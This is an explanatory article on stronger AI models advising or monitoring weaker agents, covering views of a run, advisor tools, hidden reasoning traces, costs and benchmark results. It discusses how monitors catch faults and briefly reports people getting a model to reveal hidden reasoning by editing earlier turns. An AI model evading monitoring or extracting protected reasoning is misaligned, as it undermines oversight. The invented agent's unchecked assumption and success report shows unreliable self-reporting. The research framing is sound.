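# Supervising a weaker AI agent with a stronger model, with and without sight of its reasoning

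## What does it mean for a stronger model to supervise a weaker agent?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a search engine, a code editor or a command line. Long tasks get expensive when the most capable models do all of the work, so developers sometimes give the work to a cheaper model and have a stronger one check it. The model that carries out the task is the *executor*, and the model that checks its work is the *supervisor*. The supervisor may offer advice during the task, judge the result at the end, or flag anything that looks wrong. How well it does this depends a good deal on how much of the executor's work it gets to read.

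### The loop and the record it leaves

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, then picks an action. A program outside the model runs that action and returns the result, such as the text of a file or an error message. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, call all the text the executor (the model that picks the actions) is given at step $t$ its state, $s_t$. The state starts as the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) and the task, and each turn of the loop adds an action and its result. The loop ends when the executor submits its work or runs out of budget.

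Most agents also write out reasoning between actions. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), an early version of this pattern, added free text to what the model could produce at each step. This text changes nothing outside the model and brings back no result; it only adds to what the model reads next. Yao and colleagues got this behaviour by putting worked examples in the prompt, whereas developers now train models to do it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "reasoning models" for models trained to reason at length before they act or answer. The text they write while reasoning is the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought.

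Definitions of "trajectory" vary. In Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, it means the complete record of a run, including the reasoning. A narrower definition works better for comparing supervisors with and without access to the reasoning. It limits the *trajectory* to the task, the actions and their results, and treats the reasoning trace as a separate text.

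An invented case shows why the separation matters. A company collects event logs from several offices. A function in its software turns each date into a count of seconds, and it crashes on a new batch of logs whose dates carry no time-zone offset. An executor gets the task of repairing the function so that the tests pass. The run goes like this:

1. The executor opens the file and reads the function.
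2. It runs the tests. Three of twelve fail, each on a date without an offset.
3. It writes in its reasoning trace: "No time zone on these. I'll assume they are all UTC." (UTC is the world's reference time.)
4. It edits the function, which now skips the offset step when a date has no offset.
5. It runs the tests again and all twelve pass.
6. It submits the repaired function with a message that the crash is gone.

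The assumption is wrong for the Tokyo office, which is nine hours ahead of UTC, so the software now records Tokyo's events nine hours late. The tests miss this because their author took the dates from a server that runs on UTC. The term "UTC" doesn't appear in the code or the closing message.

### What a supervisor returns

A supervisor can return a verdict (pass or fail), a score (say, a suspicion level from 0 to 100) or written advice. For the date parser, the advice might be "find out which time zone each office uses in its logs before you submit". A supervisor that returns advice is an *advisor*, though some papers call it a critic. One that returns only a verdict or a score is a *monitor*.

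The next step depends on the form of the stronger model's reply. Polezhaev and colleagues point out that a score does not improve anything by itself. It needs a procedure that uses it, such as sampling several candidate actions and keeping the best, and in some environments branching or replaying a run takes a lot of resources. Advice needs no such procedure. If the advisor writes a critique $c_t$ at step $t$, the executor continues from $s_t \oplus c_t$, the previous text with the critique appended. However, the executor can read the critique and do nothing about it. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of when to consult an advisor as a separate problem from the executor's use of the advice, which is called *uptake*. A monitor that can block an action has no uptake problem, but it leaves the executor to work out what to do instead.

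Supervisors also differ in what they judge. Outcome supervision judges only how the run ended, while process supervision judges each step. This is separate from what the supervisor can see. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026), a mathematical study of how to trace a final failure back to the stage that caused it, defines outcome supervision as a setting where the learner sees the whole trajectory but gets no label on any individual step. A supervisor could likewise read every action and return a single score for the whole run.

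Outcome supervision takes little effort, but it lets bad runs through. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that a run with errors in the middle can still earn full reward if it happens to end on the right answer. The date-parser run, for example, would get full marks from its tests. Even a small error rate per step can also make a long task likely to fail. In Emadi's example, a process has 100 steps, each correct 99% of the time. If every step has to be right, the whole process succeeds only about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$).

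Judging each step is laborious because people have to supply many of the labels. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test of how well models assess the steps of tool-using agents, relies on human annotation. A more serious problem is that it is often unclear whether a step is correct. Polezhaev and colleagues observe that an action that looks wasted may be exploration the agent needed. In the date-parser run, opening the file and running the tests were sensible, and the edit is open to objection only because the agent never made a check, so a step-by-step judge would have to penalize a missing step.

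### Routing, delegation and weak supervisors

Several other arrangements also pair a strong model with a weak one. Routing chooses which model does the task before work starts. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, train a router that estimates, from the query alone, how likely the strong model's answer is to beat the weak model's. The query goes to the strong model if the estimate reaches a set threshold. They contrast this with reward modelling, which assesses a response after it is produced. A router that receives the request "repair the date parser" can't account for a time zone problem that the executor discovers only after looking at the failing tests. In a cascade, a small model answers first and a larger one takes over if the answer looks unreliable. This is closer to supervision, but it still works by changing which model does the task.

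In delegation, the large model is in charge. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* describes an orchestrator pattern in which a lead agent plans the work, assigns parts of it and assembles the results. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) announces a tool that lets a cheaper model consult a stronger one mid-task. It presents this arrangement as the inverse, since the small model runs the task and asks for help.

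A large body of safety research studies the opposite case, in which a weaker supervisor oversees a stronger model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong models on labels from much weaker ones, which stood in for humans who will one day have to oversee systems more capable than themselves. The wider problem of how a weak human or model can reliably supervise a stronger system is called scalable oversight. Some of this work closely resembles advising. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), for instance, a weak model critiques a strong model's answer and the strong model revises it.

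A weak supervisor may be unable to tell good work from bad even when it can see everything, whereas a stronger supervisor could probably do the task itself. The stronger supervisor's failures are therefore more likely to come from what it cannot see, or from an executor that cannot follow good advice. Korbak and colleagues remark that much of the research on monitors used less capable models as monitors. A weak monitor's trouble with a trajectory is only limited evidence about how a strong one would do.

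### Three views of the same run

Suppose now that a stronger model reviews the date-parser run just before the executor submits.

In the *output view* it sees the task and the final result, here the repaired function and the closing message. A careful reader may notice that the function now treats a missing offset as zero. But the code could look the same whether the executor looked up the offices' settings and found that they all log in UTC, guessed, or never considered time zones.

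The *action view* adds every action and every tool result. The supervisor can see that the executor opened one file, ran the tests twice and never looked at the logs or the office settings, which rules out the innocent history. But it still can't tell a deliberate guess from an oversight, and time zones are only one of many things it might suspect in a date parser, along with leap years, daylight saving and the order of day and month.

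The *full view* is the action view plus the reasoning trace. The trace's sentence about UTC shows the supervisor where the run went wrong, and that the executor noticed the missing information and guessed. The supervisor can then advise checking that assumption. A strong enough supervisor could have reached the same advice from the code alone.

Even the full view is incomplete, because reasoning traces are what Korbak and colleagues call "incomplete representations" of how a model reaches its answer. The executor could have made the same edit without mentioning UTC anywhere. But Korbak and colleagues also note that a trace can contain things that training discourages a model from showing in its output, such as an intention to misbehave.

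Published studies define these views slightly differently, so it is worth checking which definition a given result uses. *GroundEval* (2026) scores agents from externally observable records and leaves out private reasoning, so that its scores do not depend on whether the reasoning is faithful. This is close to the action view. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes monitors that see only the chain of thought, only the actions, or all messages. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) defines an output monitor, which reads the prompt and the output, and a chain-of-thought monitor, which reads the prompt and the reasoning but not the output. The chain-of-thought monitor therefore sees less than a supervisor with the full view.

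Anwar and colleagues also assume that the property a monitor looks for depends only on the output and perhaps the prompt, so an ideal reader of the output would not need the trace. Both whether code games the tests and whether the executor checked the time zone may matter to a supervisor, but only the first fits this assumption reasonably well.

### Measuring supervision

The *success rate* is the share of runs in which the agent completes its task. Models behave differently from one run to the next, so researchers repeat each task. Polezhaev and colleagues, for example, run every task eight times and average the success rates across tasks. Anthropic recommends judging success by the final state of the environment, such as whether a flight reservation exists in the database, rather than by the agent's report that it booked one. Graders can also be wrong. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5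 once failed a flight-booking test because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. In the date parser example, a grader that relies on the twelve tests would make the opposite mistake and record a success.

*Gap recovered* places a supervised executor on a scale between the two models working alone:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{S_{\text{supervised}} - S_{\text{executor}}}{S_{\text{stronger}} - S_{\text{executor}}}$$

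The $S$ terms are the success rates of the executor with its supervisor, the executor alone, and the stronger model doing the task itself. If the executor alone succeeds on 40% of tasks, the stronger model on 70% and the supervised executor on 55%, supervision has recovered half of the gap. The value is negative when supervision lowers the executor's success rate, and above 1 when the supervised executor outperforms the stronger model. When the two models have nearly equal success rates, the denominator is close to zero, so small fluctuations in success can change the value a lot.

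Burns and colleagues introduced the measure for weak supervisors, with a different upper anchor (the strong model after training on correct labels), and Ong and colleagues adapted it to routing. They warn that a router that sends everything to the strong model scores a perfect 1 but saves no money. Sowietzki and colleagues therefore compute the same fraction for cost, with the two models' costs as the anchors, and subtract it from the gap recovered to get the *excess recovery*. This is positive when an arrangement does better than giving a random share of the tasks to the stronger model.

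A monitor is measured by its *detection rate*, the share of faulty runs it flags, and its *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound runs it flags by mistake. Neither rate means much without the other, because a monitor that flags every run detects every fault. When the monitor returns a score, the operator chooses the threshold above which a run is flagged. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it.

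When faults are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. If 20 of 1,000 runs are faulty, a monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate will flag 18 faulty runs and 49 sound ones, so only about a quarter of its alarms are real. Whether that is tolerable depends on what responding to an alarm involves. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a system that can easily ask the model for another attempt. In that case, even a monitor that often raises false alarms may be useful.

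### Two open questions

The developer of an executor may withhold its reasoning trace, leaving an outside supervisor with the action view at best. This raises questions about how much worse the advice gets, how many more faults a monitor misses, and whether anything else can replace the missing text. The loss looks large in the date-parser run because that example was invented with the crucial fact in the trace. In real runs, the actions alone may give the supervisor enough evidence.

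The other question is whether a supervised agent can do as well as a *self-steering model*, which has learned in training to notice and correct its own mistakes during a task, without a second model. After writing the sentence about UTC, such a model would stop and open the office settings before touching the code. It always has access to its own reasoning, which an outside supervisor may not have. But it can apply only its own judgement to that reasoning, and a stronger supervisor might catch an assumption that it would miss.

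## How does an advisor join a run, and what is it shown?

In Anthropic's advisor tool, released in April 2026, the executor decides when to call the advisor, and Anthropic's server selects the text the advisor reads. Anthropic's documentation, *Advisor tool*, describes the exchange in enough detail to follow a single call from start to finish.

### One call, step by step

A developer adds the advisor to the executor's list of tools and names the model that will advise. Anthropic's Claude tiers, from cheapest to most expensive, are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable. The server accepts only pairs in which the advisor is at least as capable as the executor, such as a Sonnet executor with an Opus advisor.

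Suppose the executor repairing the date parser calls its advisor just before it submits:

1. The executor calls the advisor tool with an empty request. Nothing it might put in the request would reach the advisor, so the call only sets the time of the consultation.
2. Anthropic's server collects the executor's transcript and passes it to the advisor as quoted text. The advisor also gets a system prompt that Anthropic wrote.
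3. The advisor thinks and then writes its advice, typically 400 to 700 tokens. (A token is a chunk of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word.) It has no tools.
4. The server discards the advisor's thinking and gives the advice to the executor.
5. The executor carries on with the task.

All of this normally happens inside one request to Anthropic, so the developer's program doesn't have to do anything between the steps. At launch, Anthropic said the advisor could reply with a plan, a correction or a signal to stop.

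The advisor has no tools in step 3, which limits what even a very strong one can contribute. The date-parser executor never opened the office settings, so the transcript contains nothing about how Tokyo records its dates. The advisor can suspect a time zone problem but can't look up the answer. It has to tell the executor to look, and then the executor has to do it.

A consultation can also fail if the advisor model is overloaded or the transcript is too long for it to read. The executor then receives an error and continues without advice, but the request as a whole still succeeds. A developer who doesn't check for these errors could believe that a run had supervision when it had none. Transcripts that exceed the length limit come from long tasks, which are the kind Anthropic recommends the tool for.

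### What the server forwards

Anthropic lists the following as part of the transcript that the advisor receives:

- the developer's system prompt
- the definitions of the executor's tools
- the earlier turns of the conversation
- the results of earlier tool calls
- the text the executor has produced so far in the current turn

This amounts to at least the action view. The last item also lets the executor address the advisor, even though the call itself carries no text. Anthropic suggests instructing the executor to call again if its evidence conflicts with the advice, and provides a sample question to ask. The executor has to put that question in its ordinary output. An executor that wrote "I'm assuming these dates are UTC" just before the call would likewise inform the advisor of a crucial assumption.

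Developers can also use the transcript to instruct the advisor. Anthropic found that the advisor follows a line in the user's message, such as a request to keep its guidance under 80 words, much more reliably when the line is addressed directly to it. This means that text in the transcript can steer the advisor, which may be undesirable for an operator who wants an independent check on the executor.

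The list does not mention the executor's *thinking blocks*, the units in which Claude models return their reasoning traces. In its suggested instructions for Haiku executors on coding tasks, Anthropic tells the executor that "your reasoning" goes to the advisor along with every tool call and result, but the general version of those instructions lists only the task, the tool calls and the results. In the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic writes that the advisor receives the full conversation, "including every tool call and result", and does not mention thinking.

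An earlier version of Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, from June 2026, gives mixed evidence on whether the advisor sees the executor's thinking. It warned developers that a setting for removing old thinking blocks from the executor's history "shifts the advisor's quoted transcript", which would make sense if the transcript contained those blocks. But the same warning said the quality of the advice was unaffected, which would be a little surprising if the advisor learned much from the blocks.

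"Reasoning" might also just mean the commentary that a model writes in its ordinary text. But some newer executors, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, can write short progress notes between tool calls, and *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide to how Claude models reason, explains that each note comes back as its own thinking block. Anthropic does not specify whether the advisor gets these notes either.

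So it is unclear whether Anthropic's advisor has the action view or the full view. In the date-parser run, only an advisor with the full view would read the sentence about UTC; otherwise it would have to work out the problem from the edit. The launch evaluations don't answer this, because every executor that had an advisor ran with thinking turned off. A developer could test it by choosing an advisor whose advice is readable and checking whether the advice ever refers to something that appears only in the executor's thinking.

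### What comes back

The executor sees the advisor's conclusions but not its reasoning. Anthropic puts a typical consultation at 1,400 to 1,800 tokens including thinking, and roughly two-thirds of those tokens never reach the executor. If the advice is to find out which time zone each office uses, the executor cannot tell whether the advisor traced a flaw through the code or is giving a routine reminder. This makes it harder to judge how much weight to give the advice when it conflicts with other evidence.

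The developer may be unable to read the advice. Advice from Claude Opus 4.8 arrives as readable text, but the server encrypts advice from Opus 5.5. The developer's program sends the encrypted string back unchanged with the next request, and the server decrypts it for the executor.

In one example, from Anthropic's tutorial *Advisor* (Avilla, 2026), Sonnet 5 was the executor and had to design the refund system for a payments service, with Opus 5 as its advisor. Phones with poor connections may send the same refund request twice, which could lead to a double refund. The executor consulted its advisor once. The advice came back redacted, but the developer could read the executor's own account of the changes it had made. The main change was to keep a lasting record of each refund request, so that a repeated request could not trigger a second payment.

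As Avilla points out, the executor reads the advice in full despite the redaction. But the redaction makes uptake hard to measure, because that requires comparing the advice with what the executor did next. The executor described its biggest change as a departure from its "initial draft", but the usage log records only 603 input tokens for the advisor, which leaves little room for a draft. The developer has no good way to tell whether the advisor corrected a draft or supplied the main idea before there was one.

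### Letting the executor write the question

To use the advisor tool from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many companies, the executor writes a prompt explaining what it wants advice on. In the June 2026 version of OpenRouter's *Advisor*, the advisor sees only this prompt by default. A developer can change a setting to forward the whole conversation as well.

By default, the executor chooses what evidence the advisor sees. The date-parser executor might ask, "Is it safe to skip the offset step when a date has no offset?" A good advisor would probably reply that this depends on where the dates come from. But the executor might instead ask how to make the code tidier, or whether twelve passing tests are enough. The advisor would then have less evidence than a supervisor with the output view, since it might not even see the repaired function.

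An executor can do better than this when it detects its own uncertainty. If it writes "I have assumed UTC, is there a reason not to?", the advisor gets the most useful sentence of the reasoning trace without searching a long transcript. But an executor can only raise problems it has detected, and a supervisor is most valuable for catching the mistakes the executor missed. Forwarding the whole transcript gives the advisor a chance to find those. Avilla similarly explains that the request in Anthropic's tool is empty because the advisor reads the entire conversation, so the executor doesn't need to write a query.

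By December 2026, OpenRouter had given each advisor a memory of its own earlier exchanges, as long as the developer sends them back with the next request. The memory lets the advisor reuse facts that the executor has already mentioned, but doesn't help with facts it never mentioned.

The advisor can also make up for a poor choice of evidence by gathering its own. In the June version of OpenRouter's tool, developers could give the advisor tools such as web search. An advisor with access to the right files could open the office settings itself and report the answer about Tokyo. OpenRouter later dropped the option to give the advisor tools. *Advisor*, the company's announcement by Rogers, describes an advisor that replies in a single turn, and it refers developers who want a helper with tools to a separate feature.

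### Why a supervisor may not get the reasoning

To build a supervisor with the full view, a developer needs the executor's reasoning trace in readable form, which is mostly unavailable for the leading commercial models.

According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic states in its current documentation that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can choose to receive a summary written by a different model, but on most recent models the thinking field is empty by default. The response also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The developer's program sends this copy back on later turns, and the server decrypts it so that the model can continue from its earlier thinking.

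Asking the executor to write out its reasoning in its ordinary answer does not reliably get around this, because on several recent models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic may refuse such requests as attempts at "reasoning extraction". An outside supervisor could still read the progress notes in summary form, but the model writes them for a person watching the agent and can skip any of them.

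Anthropic's main stated reason is *distillation*, training one model on the output of another. *Preserved thinking* describes campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts to copy the abilities of advanced models, and that particularly target the models' thinking. The copies can inherit those abilities without the safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. Anthropic also gives privacy as a reason for limiting which accounts can use a thinking block. The blocks can contain private information, and someone who shares a transcript can't see the encrypted part.

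Some of these protections affect how a developer can build a supervisor. People had found that they could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing earlier parts of a conversation, so on its newest models Anthropic checks that the text before each thinking block is unchanged. If it has changed, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to let the server drop the affected blocks. An advisor can add comments at the end of the conversation without failing this check. Rewriting earlier instructions fails it, and so does removing the advisor from the list of tools halfway through a task.

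Dropping the thinking blocks can hurt the executor. A bug in Claude Code once deleted all but the latest thinking on every turn, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Anthropic said Claude had kept working but gradually lost track of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug cleared only the thinking, so the model could not fully reconstruct its reasons from the rest of its history. An outside supervisor with the action view has that same history to work from, although a stronger model might infer more from it.

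Anthropic also limits which models can read a thinking block when a developer switches models during a conversation. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 can read blocks from Sonnet 5.5, so a stronger model can take over the task with the earlier reasoning intact. The reverse switch loses the reasoning because Anthropic deliberately restricts its transfer from advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards. These rules allow a stronger Claude model to supervise a weaker one, but they make it harder for outside researchers to study how a weak supervisor performs when it reads a strong model's reasoning.

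OpenAI has hidden raw reasoning since it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It cited the user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. It argued that a trace is useful for monitoring only if the company does not train it to look acceptable, and that it did not want to show users a trace without that training. OpenAI can then monitor the full reasoning, while outside supervisors cannot see it. OpenAI now returns encrypted reasoning that developers can store and pass back between turns, much as Anthropic does.

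Google's Gemini models can return summaries of their thinking, and users have complained about these summaries on Google's developer forum. In *Thinking with multi-turn conversation*, a developer using Gemini 2.5 Pro for long coding tasks reported that each summary looked as if the model was analysing the problem from scratch. A supervisor reading the summaries would also have trouble telling whether the model had really started over or the summaries had left out the connections to its earlier thinking. *Massive Regression*, another post, objects that a summary hides the point where the model misread a request, which the user could otherwise have corrected in the next prompt. These are individual complaints, not measurements, but they concern the kind of detail an advisor would want.

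Hidden reasoning is a bigger obstacle when the two models come from different companies. Such pairs are easy to set up. Rogers suggests a Gemini executor that consults Claude, or a GPT executor that consults DeepSeek. LiteLLM, a program that translates between different companies' interfaces, lets an OpenAI model consult a Claude advisor, according to its *Advisor Tool* documentation. It presents the advisor to the executor as an ordinary tool, intercepts the call, queries the advisor itself and inserts the reply. But LiteLLM can only forward text that it can read, so if OpenAI encrypts the executor's reasoning, the Claude advisor gets only the action view and perhaps a summary.

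A company that runs both models could avoid this problem by decrypting the executor's reasoning on its own servers and showing it to the advisor without revealing it to the developer. A developer can also avoid the problem by running an executor with downloadable weights on its own machines, where the developer can record everything the model writes.

### What a consultation costs

The advisor's tokens cost more than the executor's, so the savings depend on how much of the work the executor does. The documentation gives token counts for one short exchange with a single consultation. The table below prices those tokens at the October 2026 list rates in Anthropic's *Pricing*, with Sonnet 5.5 as the executor ($2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens) and Opus 5.5 as the advisor ($4 and $20).

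| Stage | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor, before the advice | 412 | 89 | $0.0017 |
| Advisor | 823 | 1,612 | $0.0355 |
| Executor, after the advice | 1,348, plus 412 from cache | 442 | $0.0072 |
| Total | | | $0.0444 |

The advisor accounts for 80% of the bill. If Opus 5.5 had done the task alone, with the same 412 input tokens and 531 output tokens, the task would have cost about $0.012, not counting any extra thinking it might have done. On a task this short, consulting the stronger model costs more than using it for everything. In Avilla's refund example, where the executor had to write a whole design document, the consultation cost $0.07 out of a total of $0.21.

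On a long task, the advisor's reading becomes the main expense. If it writes 1,600 tokens and reads a transcript of $T$ tokens, one consultation costs

$$\$0.032 + T \times \frac{\$4}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

The two terms are equal when the transcript is 8,000 tokens long. At 100,000 tokens, the reading costs $0.40 and the whole consultation about $0.43. Using Sonnet instead of Opus as the executor saves $10 per million output tokens, so Sonnet has to write about 43,000 tokens to recover the cost of the consultation. The true figure is somewhat lower, because new input also costs less with Sonnet.

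Caching can reduce the cost of repeated reading. The server stores the transcript after one consultation, and the stored part costs much less to read at the next. Storing it costs extra, though, and Anthropic estimates that caching saves money only from about the third consultation in a conversation. Claude Code doesn't cache the advisor's reading, so each consultation there costs the full price of reading the whole transcript.

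The advisor's output can also far exceed the typical figure. On a hard reasoning benchmark, Anthropic measured averages of about 4,200 to 5,900 tokens per consultation, or $0.08 to $0.12 at Opus 5.5 prices. Capping the output at 2,048 tokens cut the average about sevenfold with no detectable loss of quality, though the test had only 40 runs per setting.

OpenRouter's default avoids most of the reading cost. A 500-token question costs $0.002 to read at Opus 5.5 prices, compared with $0.40 for the 100,000-token transcript. But the advisor then has to rely on what the executor chooses to include.

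## How much of the stronger model's ability does advice pass on?

When Anthropic launched its advisor tool in April 2026, it published two very different results for the same advisor, Opus 4.6. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with the advisor. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 software repair tasks in nine programming languages, Sonnet 4.6 gained only 2.7 percentage points.

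### The launch results and later pairings

The BrowseComp test had 1,266 questions with one attempt at each, so chance could move either score by two or three points at most. Haiku's gain of 21.5 points is clearly real. The announcement gives no score for Opus working alone, so it's harder to say how much of Opus's ability that gain represents. Even with advice from Opus, the cheapest model, Haiku, scored 29% below what the middle model, Sonnet, scored alone, which implies about 58% for Sonnet. But Haiku and its advisor together cost 85% less per task than Sonnet.

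The 2.7-point gain on SWE-bench Multilingual reflects more than the advisor's help. According to the footnotes, the run with the advisor also turned off Sonnet's thinking and added a system prompt telling it when to consult, so the gain is the net effect of all three changes. If thinking helps Sonnet on these tasks, the advisor contributed more than 2.7 points. Some of the reported 11.9% saving per task may likewise come from thinking tokens that Sonnet no longer wrote. Because the advised executors had no reasoning trace to hide, the launch results can't be used to measure how much hiding one hurts performance.

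A later pairing looks much stronger. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* reports that Sonnet 5 with a Fable 5 advisor scored within 10% of Fable 5 on SWE-bench Pro, another set of software tasks, at 63% of the price. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, the pair reached about 92% of Fable's score, and Sonnet consulted Fable about once per task.

However, 92% of the stronger model's score doesn't show how much of the gap between the models advice recovered, because that also depends on how the weaker model scores alone. Suppose Fable solves 80% of the tasks, so the pair solves 73.6%. If Sonnet alone solves 60%, advice has recovered 68% of the gap. If Sonnet alone solves 70%, advice has recovered 36%, and if Sonnet alone solves 73.6%, advice has recovered none of it.

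Anthropic also tells developers that the benefit shrinks as the executor's ability approaches the advisor's. The gain in points should shrink, since fewer tasks remain that only the advisor could solve, but the share of the gap recovered may not, because the gap shrinks too. Developers can also use an advisor to replace some of the executor's own effort. In Anthropic's coding tests, Sonnet at medium effort with an Opus advisor did about as well as Sonnet at its default effort, and it cost less.

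### A controller that learns when to ask

Sowietzki and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, measured the performance of both the weaker and the stronger model. The weaker model, the executor, was Google's Gemini 3 Flash at low reasoning effort, and the stronger model, the advisor, was Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort. They tested the pair on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software projects), 50 from Terminal-Bench 2.1 (varied work on a command line) and 40 customer-service conversations from the telecom part of τ²-bench. They ran each set-up three times.

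A small separate program, ARIA, decides when to ask for advice, which Anthropic's tool leaves to the executor. The agent has an orchestrator that gives the executor its instructions, and ARIA can call the advisor before each new instruction, when progress stalls, or just before the executor delivers its work. It knows only three things about the run:

- the stage: the first decision point, the next two, any later one, or delivery
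- what the latest step returned: nothing yet, clean output or an error
- whether the advisor has already given advice in this run

That makes $4 \times 3 \times 2 = 24$ possible states. Just before submission, the date-parser run would be in the state "delivery, clean output, no earlier advice".

ARIA learns from practice runs, each of which earns a reward of

$$G = Y - \kappa N$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, $N$ is the number of consultations, and $\kappa$ is the price of each one. Sowietzki and colleagues set the price from real costs. On SWE-bench a consultation cost $0.049 on average, and consulting at every opportunity cost $0.166 per run. They multiplied the ratio of the two by 0.10, which gives $\kappa \approx 0.029$. A consultation is therefore worth its price only if it raises the chance of success by about three percentage points.

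ARIA learns when to consult without changing either language model. During practice, it sometimes chooses at random whether to consult. For each state, it records the average reward after consulting and the average after not consulting, counting only the consultations still to come. After about 150 runs, it stops updating these averages and from then on chooses the option with the higher one.

When ARIA does consult, the advisor receives the task and the available context of the run, without summarizing or truncation, so it has at least the action view. It has no tools. Sowietzki and colleagues do not specify whether the context includes the executor's thinking, but Gemini models return at most a summary of their thinking, so the advisor probably never saw the raw trace.

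On SWE-bench the executor alone solved 18% of the tasks, the stronger model alone solved 62%, and the executor with ARIA solved 48%:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{48 - 18}{62 - 18} = \frac{30}{44} \approx 68\%$$

The figure was 44% on Terminal-Bench and 81% on τ²-bench. ARIA cost 35% to 48% as much as using the stronger model for everything. On SWE-bench, sending a random 68% of the tasks to the stronger model would be expected to achieve the same 48% success rate as ARIA, but would have cost about $35 for the 50 tasks, compared with $22 for ARIA.

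These percentages are rough because the stronger model's success rate on SWE-bench varied between runs, with a standard deviation of seven points. If its true rate were 55% or 69%, the same 48% would be a recovery of 81% or 59%, respectively.

Sowietzki and colleagues compared ARIA with ten other conditions. Those that used an advisor allowed up to four calls to it per run, unless the table gives a different limit.

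| Condition | Rule | SWE-bench | Cost of 50 SWE-bench tasks | Terminal-Bench | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor only | No advisor | 18.0% | $11.48 | 21.3% | 72.5% |
| Advisor only | Stronger model does the task | 62.0% | $45.90 | 51.3% | 98.3% |
| RouteLLM | Picks one of the models before the task starts | 30.0% | $25.03 | 28.0% | 88.3% |
| FrugalGPT | Executor first, stronger model if the result scores badly | 31.3% | $22.61 | 22.0% | 78.3% |
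| AutoMix | Executor first, then a self-check, then the stronger model if needed | 52.0% | $59.68 | 22.0% | 97.5% |
| Plan | Consults once, at the first opportunity | 24.0% | $10.90 | 24.0% | 70.0% |
| Heuristic | Consults at the start, at the end and when stuck | 41.3% | $21.50 | 34.7% | 83.3% |
| Always | Consults at every opportunity until the calls run out | 34.0% | $21.39 | 35.3% | 87.5% |
| LLM-Router | The orchestrator decides when to consult | 29.3% | $15.77 | 30.0% | 87.5% |
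| Random | Consults at random, about as often as ARIA | 28.0% | $17.33 | 30.7% | 85.8% |
| ARIA | Learned table | 48.0% | $22.09 | 34.7% | 93.3% |

AutoMix beat ARIA on SWE-bench and τ²-bench, but it cost more than the stronger model alone because many tasks were paid for twice. RouteLLM cost slightly more than ARIA on SWE-bench and solved far fewer tasks.

ARIA had an advantage over the fixed schedules because it practised on tasks from the same benchmarks. For SWE-bench, Sowietzki and colleagues also left out practice tasks that neither model could solve. A developer with a mixed workload and no practice runs would probably do worse.

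### The same amount of advice at different moments

On SWE-bench, Random, Heuristic and ARIA used almost the same amount of advice (2.5 to 2.8 consultations per run) but solved 28%, 41% and 48% of the tasks, respectively. The 20-point gap between Random and ARIA is much larger than the variation between runs. The gap between ARIA and Heuristic is less certain, and the two tied on Terminal-Bench.

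Always did worse than Heuristic on SWE-bench, probably because of the limit of four calls. Always uses them at the first four opportunities, so a long run ends with no calls left to review the work. When Sowietzki and colleagues raised the limit to ten, Always's success rate rose from 34.0% to 54.7%, which is better than ARIA and recovers 83% of the gap. It used nearly twice as many consultations as ARIA and cost about $28. On SWE-bench, then, a developer who is willing to pay for more consultations can largely make up for poor timing. On τ²-bench, however, the higher limit lowered success.

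More than half of ARIA's SWE-bench consultations came at delivery. Its random choices during practice let us estimate how much a consultation helped in a given state. When the output was clean and the advisor had not yet spoken, a review at delivery raised the estimated chance of success by 54 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 15 to 85. The date-parser run reaches this state after its twelve tests pass, so a consultation there would probably help, though the interval is very wide. An advisor who objects at delivery also gives the executor an extra round of revision, so some of the benefit may come from the second attempt rather than the advice.

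On τ²-bench, 82% of ARIA's consultations came in the middle of the run. Advice at the end of a customer conversation may come too late, perhaps because the agent has already changed the customer's account or told them something wrong.

Models that decide for themselves when to ask for advice tend to ask rarely and late. The orchestrator in the LLM-Router condition had repeated chances to consult the advisor but did so only 0.41 times per SWE-bench run, and 77% of those requests came in the final third of the run. For ARIA, the share was 47%. The date-parser executor, for example, had no error message to prompt a request.

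Anthropic also found that executors ask for advice too rarely, particularly on coding tasks. If an executor had not asked in its first turn, Anthropic added a short reminder before the second. This raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by about 7 points, had no measurable effect on Sonnet, and slightly lowered Opus's pass rate.

Haiku consulted the advisor immediately in 98% of the attempts with a reminder, and Sonnet in 74%. But on workloads where the executor normally first asked for advice at turn seven or later, a reminder at turn two coincided with a drop of 3 to 4 points. Anthropic's explanation is that such an early call gives the advisor little to read and can displace a better call later.

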